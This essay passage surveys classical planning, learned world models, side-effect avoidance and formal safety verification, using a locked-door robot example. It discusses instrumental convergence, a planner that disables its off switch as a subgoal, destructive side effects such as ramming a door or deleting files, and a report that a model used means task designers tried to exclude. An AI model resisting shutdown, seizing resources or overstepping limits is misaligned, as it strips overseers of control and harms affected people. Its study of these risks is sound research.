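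Game players have to remember what earlier moves did and didn't change. Alaswad and colleagues wrote the rules of a new game, FLUX, in ordinary English, and language models read the rules and played from text. Their opponents learned by reinforcement learning in a simulator that was built from the same rules and kept track of the state for them. The opponents won about 79% of the time and the language models about 11%. The language models made illegal moves and lost track of the position, as one would expect if persistence were the difficulty. But only their opponents had practised the game, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the advantage came from the stored state and how much from practice.

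### Accurate predictions without a coherent model

A schema planner identifies a state by which atoms are true, regardless of the actions that led to it. If a robot picks up a key and unlocks a door, it reaches the same state as if it had picked up the key, dropped it, picked it up again and then unlocked the door. The planner therefore makes the same predictions in both cases. A network that predicts from a history of observations is not guaranteed to do so.

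Vafa and colleagues gave their taxi networks pairs of different routes that arrive at the same intersection with the same destination, and checked whether each network allowed the same turns afterwards. A perfect model scores 1. The network trained on shortest routes scored 0.10 and the one trained on random walks scored 0.50. Yet both did very well on the usual tests. Nearly all their predicted turns were legal, and the researchers could read the taxi's current intersection from each network's internal numbers more than 90% of the time. When the researchers drew the street map that the random-walk network's routes implied, it contained streets running in impossible directions and passing over other streets.

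An example in the same paper shows how a model can predict well despite having learned little. Two players drop disks into a grid with seven columns and 1,000 rows, and any column that isn't full is a legal move. A program that picks a column at random, without looking at the grid, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions. Predicting one legal step at a time is too easy a test when most steps are legal.

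It is less clear how much the incoherence matters in practice. The random-walk network had an impossible map but still completed 97% of its routes when half of its turns were replaced. Evidently, a model can navigate a city well enough even if its overall map is wrong. The network trained on shortest routes had a worse form of the same defect, and a few detours were enough to make it fail.

A learned model can predict accurately and still fail when used for a new purpose. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a network on ten million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' positions with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. The researchers then trained it further to predict the force between each planet and its sun, and searched for the formula that best described its answers. Newton's law makes the force proportional to the product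 of the two masses divided by the square of the distance. The network's answers fitted a different formula in each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's. In three of the formulas, the force didn't depend on distance.

The network may not have needed forces to predict orbits, since Kepler predicted them from their shapes decades before Newton explained them. A planner, however, has to predict the effects of its actions. The shape of an orbit shows where a planet will go only if nothing interferes, and predicting where it will go after a push requires something like Newton's law. The orbits in the training data contained no actions, so the result doesn't show that a model trained on actions would fail in the same way. It does show that a model can predict almost perfectly without having learned a general law.

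The same researchers found a similar pattern when they trained a network on lists of moves from the board game Othello and then had it reconstruct the board. The reconstructed board was often wrong, but it often had exactly the same legal moves as the real one. The network had kept as much of the position as its original task required. If the weight of the box never matters in a robot's recordings, the robot's model may also leave out weight, as the person who wrote the eight atoms did.

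### The limits compared

The last column of the table gives the change from schemas to learned models.

| Limit | Schemas | Simulator | Learned world model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Available actions | the actions the author names | the inputs the program accepts | the outputs the designer provides | kept, but less restrictive when the outputs are small and general |
| Effects of actions | what the author writes | what the program computes | what the network learns from recordings | moved to the data |
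| Vocabulary | the author's atoms and objects | the program's variables | whatever training leads the network to represent | moved to the data |
| Unfamiliar actions | no prediction, so no plan | a result, which is wrong if the program leaves out the relevant physics | a result, often with no sign that it is unreliable | moved, and harder to notice |
| Long plans | exact according to the description | repeatable, but can drift from reality | errors feed into later predictions | worse |
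| Things that stay the same | the STRIPS assumption preserves them | the program's memory preserves them | the network has to learn to preserve them | worse, though it can also learn what moves by itself |
| Mistakes a planner can exploit | wrong or missing lines | bugs and simplified physics | errors anywhere in the network | kept, and harder to find |
| One situation reached in two ways | the same state by definition | the same state if the stored values match | possibly two states with different predictions | worse |

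## Subgoals and side effects in a closed model

When STRIPS works back from "robot in room 2" to "holding the key", it forms an instrumental subgoal, a condition that matters only because it helps reach the final goal. The planner derives this subgoal from the final goal and the action schemas, so changing either can remove it.

### Landmarks

Some subgoals are landmarks, facts that are true at some point in every plan for a problem. *Ordered Landmarks in Planning* (Hoffmann, Porteous and Sebastia, 2011) also counts the starting facts and the goal as landmarks. The informative landmarks in the locked-door problem are the other two, "holding the key" and "door unlocked". The keyless room has no plan, so every atom is a landmark by definition, even "key in room 2". Landmarks are therefore useful only when a plan exists.

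Deciding whether a fact is a landmark is PSPACE-complete, so Hoffmann and colleagues use a method that finds only some of them. It first works back from the goal. Go and push are the only ways into room 2, and both require the robot to be in room 1 and the door to be unlocked, so these two facts become candidates. Push also requires the box to be in room 1, but go doesn't, so the box's position is not a candidate. Working back from "door unlocked" adds "holding the key" as another candidate.

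The program then tests each candidate by removing every action that adds it and checking whether the goal is still reachable. To make this fast, the test ignores all delete lists, so atoms only accumulate. Without the two pick actions, no action is applicable at the start, so the goal is unreachable. Ignoring deletions can only make these problems easier, so every real plan must also include holding the key. The test misses some landmarks because a goal that is unreachable without the candidate may become reachable when deletions are ignored.

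The test is necessary because the first stage considers only the earliest actions that could produce a fact. In one of Hoffmann and colleagues' examples, a traveller can get from city A to city D through E, or take a longer road through B and C. The first stage proposes E as a landmark because it finds the short road first. The test rejects E because the traveller can still reach D without it.

The ramming schema has the same effect on the key as the second road has on E. With ramming on the list, the robot can reach its goal without the pick actions, so "holding the key" is no longer a landmark, although "door unlocked" still is. The robot's goal is unchanged, but the shortest plan falls from three steps to two and leaves the key where it was.

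Planners use landmarks to divide a problem into smaller ones. Hoffmann and colleagues tried this on eight kinds of problem. Two versions of the planner FF became consistently faster, and the planner LPG became faster on about half of the eight, though the plans were usually slightly longer. Researchers still use landmarks in planning, for instance in *Landmark-Assisted Monte Carlo Planning* (2025). They also use them to guess another agent's goal from its behaviour, which *The More the Merrier?!* (2020) studies.

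### Subgoals that serve many goals

Four atoms besides "holding the key" are false at the start of the locked-door problem. The table shows, for each of these atoms as the goal, whether every plan must include holding the key.

| Goal | With the five schemas | With ramming added |
|---|---|---|
| door unlocked | yes | no |
| robot in room 2 | yes | no |
| box in room 2 | yes | no |
| key in room 2 | yes | yes |

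With the original schemas, an observer who doesn't know which of the four goals the robot has can still predict that it will pick up the key. Once ramming is added, that prediction is safe only if the goal is to move the key.

In 2008 Steve Omohundro made the much more general claim that highly capable AI systems with almost any goal would have reason to preserve themselves, keep their goals unchanged and acquire resources. A system built to maximise the number of paperclips, for example, would avoid destruction if it predicted that its destruction would mean fewer paperclips. In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom refined this into the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue certain subgoals.

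Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, turned part of the argument into mathematics. Their universe consists of separate regions, each in some state. At every step the agent acts in each region, and the resources it has determine which actions are possible. Its utility is a sum over the final states of the regions:

U(s) = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

The agent is indifferent to a region if that region's term is the same whatever happens there. To examine when the agent will still take resources from such a region, Benson-Tilsen and Soares consider actions that recover the resources they use, such as building solar panels that eventually produce more energy than their construction used.

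Suppose the agent is indifferent to one region. Let u be the best total it can achieve in the other regions without resources from that region, and let v be the total it can achieve in them with those resources. If v > u, every optimal strategy takes resources from the region, because a strategy that takes none gets at most u elsewhere, and the region itself contributes the same amount either way. If the agent does care about the region, but the region's best and worst states differ in value by only Δ, the conclusion still holds when v > u + Δ.

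Their example is a universe of bits. The agent can burn a bit, which destroys it and yields one unit of energy, or spend a unit of energy to change a 0 to a 1. It wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. Suppose a region it doesn't care about contains 0110, and one it does care about contains 0000. The agent burns all four bits in the first region and uses the energy to turn the second into 1111. If people lived in the first region and cared about the pattern 0110, they would lose it.

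In the model, the agent trades only when trade yields more than seizing the resources would. Plentiful resources elsewhere do not stop the agent from stripping a region, unless doing so would use more resources than it yields. Some critics had suggested instead that powerful systems would trade with people, or leave them alone because resources are plentiful elsewhere.

The key in the locked-door problem is roughly a resource in this sense. The robot is indifferent to where the key is, but can achieve more with it than without it. Once the robot can ram the door, it does equally well without the key, so v no longer exceeds u and the theorem does not imply that the robot must take the key.

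The theorem assumes an agent that chooses the best of all the strategies its universe allows. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that this makes the agent "more or less omniscient", and that the result may have little bearing on which strategies a limited algorithm will find. A closed planner is limited because, unlike their agent, it does not represent every option physically available to it.

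Philosophers have also questioned how much can be predicted from such results. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the claim that power is a convergent goal but thinks the claim may be of limited use for prediction. Thorstad, in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, examines Benson-Tilsen and Soares's theorem among others.

### A planner without an atom for its off switch

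Suppose a person can turn the robot off with a switch that the five schemas don't mention. The planner cannot plan to disable the switch, and in its model nobody interrupts a plan.

The robot can still obstruct the person by accident. If the switch is on the wall just inside room 2, a plan that ends with pushing the box through the door may leave the box in front of the switch. The description gives the planner no basis for choosing between that plan and one in which the robot walks through without the box. To make the planner keep the switch accessible, its designer would have to add something to the description.

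Adding an atom for the switch would change little by itself. The author could add the atom "switch works", which is true at the start, and a schema, "disable", which deletes it. Since no other schema uses the atom, disabling the switch would only make plans longer.

Disabling the switch becomes a subgoal when the author also describes what the switch does. Suppose every action requires the atom "robot on", and unlocking the door sets off an alarm that prompts someone to turn the robot off if the switch works. The author writes this as a conditional effect of unlock, which deletes "robot on" if "switch works" is true. With these schemas, every plan for reaching room 2 must disable the switch before unlocking the door. The shortest plan has four steps: pick up the key, disable the switch, unlock the door and go through.

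A disabled switch is now a landmark, and the search procedure hasn't changed. The planner disables the switch for the same reason that it picks up the key. If the author adds a ramming action and only the lock sets off the alarm, the shortest plan is again to ram the door and go through, without disabling the switch. Benson-Tilsen and Soares suggest representing an agent's death in a similar way, with world states after which its actions have no effect. They call this crude because their model otherwise treats the agent as separate from its environment.

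One can take such cases as evidence that the convergence argument needs a rich model as well as a goal and a powerful search. A chess program may beat every human player, but it can't plan to protect its power supply if its model contains only the board and the legal moves. On this reading, the argument would apply only to systems whose models connect their own operation, and ways of protecting it, to their goals.

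A defender of the argument can reply that it never applied to planners like STRIPS. Omohundro's paperclip system preserves itself because it predicts what would happen if it were destroyed, which STRIPS couldn't do. Any system that acts capably in the real world has to predict much of what people and computers will do. On this view, early planners ignored their off switches because their models were poor, which also kept them from doing most useful work.

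Both sides can accept that the subgoal depends on the model, but they still disagree about which future systems will have such a model. A company could probably leave the off switch out of a delivery scheduler's model without making the scheduler less useful. The off switch is much harder to leave out when an agent is trained on internet text, which contains many descriptions of people turning machines off. In METR's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol also used means that the task designers had tried to exclude. The reply that early models were merely poor therefore seems the stronger view for general-purpose agents.

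An agent that can represent its off switch may not search for ways to disable it, or may have stronger reasons to leave it alone. Conversely, a program that learns by trial and error might come to avoid its off switch without predicting anything, if attempts that ended early earned less reward.

### When damage costs nothing

A planner can't protect anything its model omits. To prevent damage to the door, the modeler must add an atom for damage and also specify that the planner should avoid it. Otherwise, even if ramming makes "door damaged" true, the planner will ram the door to save a step when the key is in the room, because the goal is only for the robot to be in room 2.

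Weld and Etzioni (1994) proposed a general way to do this in *The First Law of Robotics*. The title refers to Isaac Asimov's fictional rule that a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. In one of their examples, a program has to reduce disk usage below 90% and does so by deleting irreplaceable files.

"The First Law of Robotics" (Weld and Etzioni, 1994) adds two kinds of constraint to classical planning. If C is a condition, *dont-disturb(C)* means that no step of a plan may leave C false if it was true at the start. The weaker *restore(C)* lets the plan make C false temporarily but requires the plan to make it true again by the end, unless the goal requires otherwise. Dont-disturb takes priority over the user's goal, and the goal takes priority over restore. A planner will therefore reject a goal that it can achieve only by violating a dont-disturb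 constraint, but it will violate a restore constraint if it can't achieve the goal otherwise.

Both constraints compare the result with the starting state. If a user wants certain files to stay private and one of them is already public, the agent doesn't have to make it private. This also means dont-disturb constraints can never contradict each other, since doing nothing satisfies them all.

Before adding an action to a plan, the planner checks the action's effects against every dont-disturb constraint. If it finds a conflict, it has four possible responses:

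- Disavow: the effect was already true at the start, so the action is harmless.
- Confront: the effect occurs only under some condition, so the planner makes sure that the condition is false.
- Evade: the constraint offers an alternative, so the planner makes the alternative true.
- Refuse: the planner drops the action and looks for another.

The user might require that every file on the disk either still exist or have a copy on tape. Deleting a paper with no copy violates this. The planner can't disavow the effect, since the file existed at the start, and can't confront it, since deletion is unconditional. It can evade the problem by copying the paper to tape first, or refuse to delete it.

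A similar constraint would protect the door. The author adds the atom "door intact", puts it on the delete list of ram, and writes dont-disturb(door intact). If the key is in the room, the planner now uses it instead of ramming the door. Without the key, it reports that it can't carry out the order. But if the author adds the atom and the constraint but forgets to put the atom on the delete list, the STRIPS assumption implies that ramming leaves the door intact, so the plan passes the check and the robot breaks the door.

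Restore is less reliable even with a correct description. Weld and Etzioni's planner first achieves the goal and then tries to clean up. Given restore(door intact), it might choose ramming, then find no schema for repairing a door and abandon the repair. It wouldn't go back and use the key instead. Weld and Etzioni noticed this kind of failure but did not encounter it in the cases they investigated, where most actions were easy to reverse.

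Weld and Etzioni left several harder questions open. A planner making an omelette has to break some eggs, and finding the plan that breaks the fewest may require examining every plan. Asimov's clause about inaction is harder still, because an agent that prevents people from harming themselves needs to know what they are trying to do. Weld and Etzioni guessed that users would find such an agent extremely annoying. Later work has made the basic idea more efficient. *Classical Planning with Avoid Conditions* (Steinmetz, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022) requires a chosen formula to stay false throughout a plan, and its planner learns to recognise states from which it can no longer avoid the formula.

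### Minimising side effects

A constraint protects only the conditions someone has chosen. *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, 2022) aims to protect things the user hadn't thought to mention. Its simplest method counts every atom that differs between the start and the end of a plan, except those specified in the goal, and looks for the plan with the lowest count.

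The table applies this count to four plans for the locked door. Leaving room 1 and unlocking the door count as side effects of every plan, because the goal mentions only room 2.

| Plan | Steps | Side effects | With an atom for damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| use the key, carry it through | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| use the key, push the box through | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| use the key, put it back, go through | 4 | 2 | 2 |
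| ram the door, go through | 2 | 2 | 3 |

Without an atom for damage, ramming has as few side effects as the most careful plan, and fewer than carrying the key into room 2. It is also the shortest plan. Adding the atom makes using the key and putting it back the best plan, even though the user never specified that damage is bad. The method can therefore protect things the user forgot to mention, but only if the description has atoms for them and the schemas correctly specify what changes them.

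The count also weights all changes equally, so Klassen and colleagues proposed considering a plan's effects on others in the environment. In their main example, a robot truck drives to a factory and leaves oil on every square it touches. A beaver may want to reach a tree or some wood, and a raccoon may want to wash its hands in a fountain, but neither will cross oil. The direct route makes all three goals impossible. With a suitable route, the truck can make only one goal impossible by cleaning the right squares, up to a limit of three. The raccoon may have to take a different route, which Klassen and colleagues count separately as interference with its plan.

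To find such plans with an ordinary planner, they add bookkeeping actions to the problem. Once the truck reaches its goal, the planner copies the resulting state. It then lets each animal try to reach each of its goals, restoring the copied state between attempts. Skipping a goal as unreachable has a cost, so in the lowest-cost plan the truck leaves as many of these goals reachable as possible.

Klassen and colleagues tested the methods on twelve problems from four domains. The table gives four of the results. "Changes" are atoms that the plan changed although the goal didn't require it, and "blocked" is the number of others' goals that became impossible.

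| Problem | Ordinary plan | Fewest changes | Fewest blocked goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| wildlife | 17 changes, 3 blocked | 13 changes, 3 blocked | 1 blocked |
| floortile-a | 6 changes, 0 blocked | 2 changes, 1 blocked | 0 blocked |
| floortile-c | 5 changes, 1 blocked | 1 change, 0 blocked | 0 blocked |
| storage-c | 14 changes, 2 blocked | 10 changes, 0 blocked | 0 blocked |

Changing less did not always help the others. In floortile-a, the plan with the fewest changes blocked a goal that the ordinary plan had left open. Protecting goals directly worked better but was slow, taking between 16 and 97 seconds for these four problems, compared with about half a second for an ordinary plan.

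Someone still has to list the goals to protect, and the description has to represent whatever would block those goals. Suppose a resident in room 1 wants to be able to lock the door, and the lock schema requires only the key. If the robot carries the key into room 2, the resident can no longer lock the door, so the planner counts that goal as blocked. If the robot rams the door instead, the key stays in room 1. The description still implies that the resident can lock the smashed door, because "door unlocked" covers both an open lock and a broken door. The planner would therefore rank ramming the door as less harmful to the resident than taking the key.

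Klassen and colleagues acknowledge that their approach needs a representation rich enough "to tell whether a vase is broken". They think hand-written models often lack atoms for such details, which may be why planning researchers had paid little attention to side effects. Models learned from data might have larger vocabularies. Klassen, McIlraith and Muise (2022), in *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models*, expect larger vocabularies to help planners notice side effects that users missed, but also expect users to specify their goals less completely. Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, think any practical model will inevitably be somewhat incomplete.

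### Safety proofs and what the model leaves out

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, propose making explicit models the basis of AI safety. Their system has three parts. A world model describes what the AI's outputs would do, a safety specification defines which results are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the AI satisfies the specification according to the world model, or at least puts a limit on the probability that it doesn't.

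The earlier check of the 14 reachable states, which found none with the robot in room 2 and the door locked, is a small proof of this kind. It does not cover damage, or ramming the door if the real robot can do that.

Dalrymple and colleagues address this difficulty in their definition, which requires the world model to cover every potential effect relevant to the specification and, if feasible, to err on the side of including too much. For example, a cautious model might allow the door either to break or to hold whenever the box hits it. A proof that covers both outcomes is valid whichever one occurs. But the verifier can approve fewer actions as the model allows more outcomes, and it can't approve any if the model allows anything to happen after any action.

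Dalrymple and colleagues also rank world models by how much safety each would provide. A black-box simulator trained on data is near the bottom. Causal models that human experts have fully audited rank higher, and models formally proven to agree with the laws of physics rank higher still. They point out that even a perfect model of physics would not be enough, because whether a molecule is poisonous also depends on facts about human cells.

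They give three replies to the objection that the world is too complex to model accurately. One is that the model can include its own uncertainty. If the probability that it is wrong is at most ε at each of n steps, a plan it predicts to be safe is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Justifying ε is difficult because it has to account for kinds of mistakes that nobody has thought of. Whoever wrote the five schemas could test them a thousand times with the key in the room and conclude that ε is tiny, without ever learning that a door can break.

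They also argue that an AI that could reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans would need an accurate model of the world, so such models must be possible. This seems right, but a model inside a neural network is not necessarily one that people can read and check. A safety model also has to cover everything the AI might do, whereas an attacker needs to predict only the results of its own plan.

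The remaining reply is that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is an advantage over a network that nobody can inspect. A reader can see at a glance that, under the five schemas, only a key can open the door. But to notice that this is false, the reader has to think of another way to open it.

Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules, and that nobody could measure the starting conditions accurately enough for strong proofs. Martinez Suñe answers that the proposal doesn't require a failure rate of zero, because a specification can set an acceptable probability of harm. This answers the demand for certainty, but a probability calculated from the model still leaves out any possibility the model omits.

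People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest allowing for a set of possible behaviours instead of predicting what each person will do. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of the proposal, asks how anyone could produce a set that reliably covers human psychology. If the set is too small, the proof may not cover some way of manipulating someone. If it allows a person to do anything after reading a message, the verifier could hardly approve an AI that sends messages.

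In *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, Young argues that specifying correct behaviour has fundamental limits, and reports that even a simplified form of self-verification is NP-complete. The complexity result is probably less worrying than the limits on specification, because classical planning is at least as hard in the worst case and planners still solve many useful problems.

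Monitoring can catch some omissions. In Dalrymple and colleagues' design for a self-driving car, a monitor checks during the drive whether the model's assumptions still hold, and a backup system takes over if they don't. In a comment on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, one critic of the wider proposal strongly supports monitoring but thinks needing it undermines the claim to have a guarantee. A monitor at the locked door could stop the robot when it first hits the door with the box, but that would be too late if the first impact broke the door.

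The proposal looks most promising where engineers can build the environment to fit the model. Dalrymple and colleagues' examples include translating programs between languages, machines that provably reject a login without the right credentials, and DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Checking DNA orders against a fixed list is feasible but protects only against what is on the list. Proving that no product could harm anyone is far harder. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds compares such demands in biology to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

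Even software has an environment that its model may leave out. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into some formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. They propose extending the proofs down to the hardware and adding sensors that erase secret keys when someone tampers with the machine. The proofs would cover the kinds of attack that designers have described, and the sensors might also detect others.
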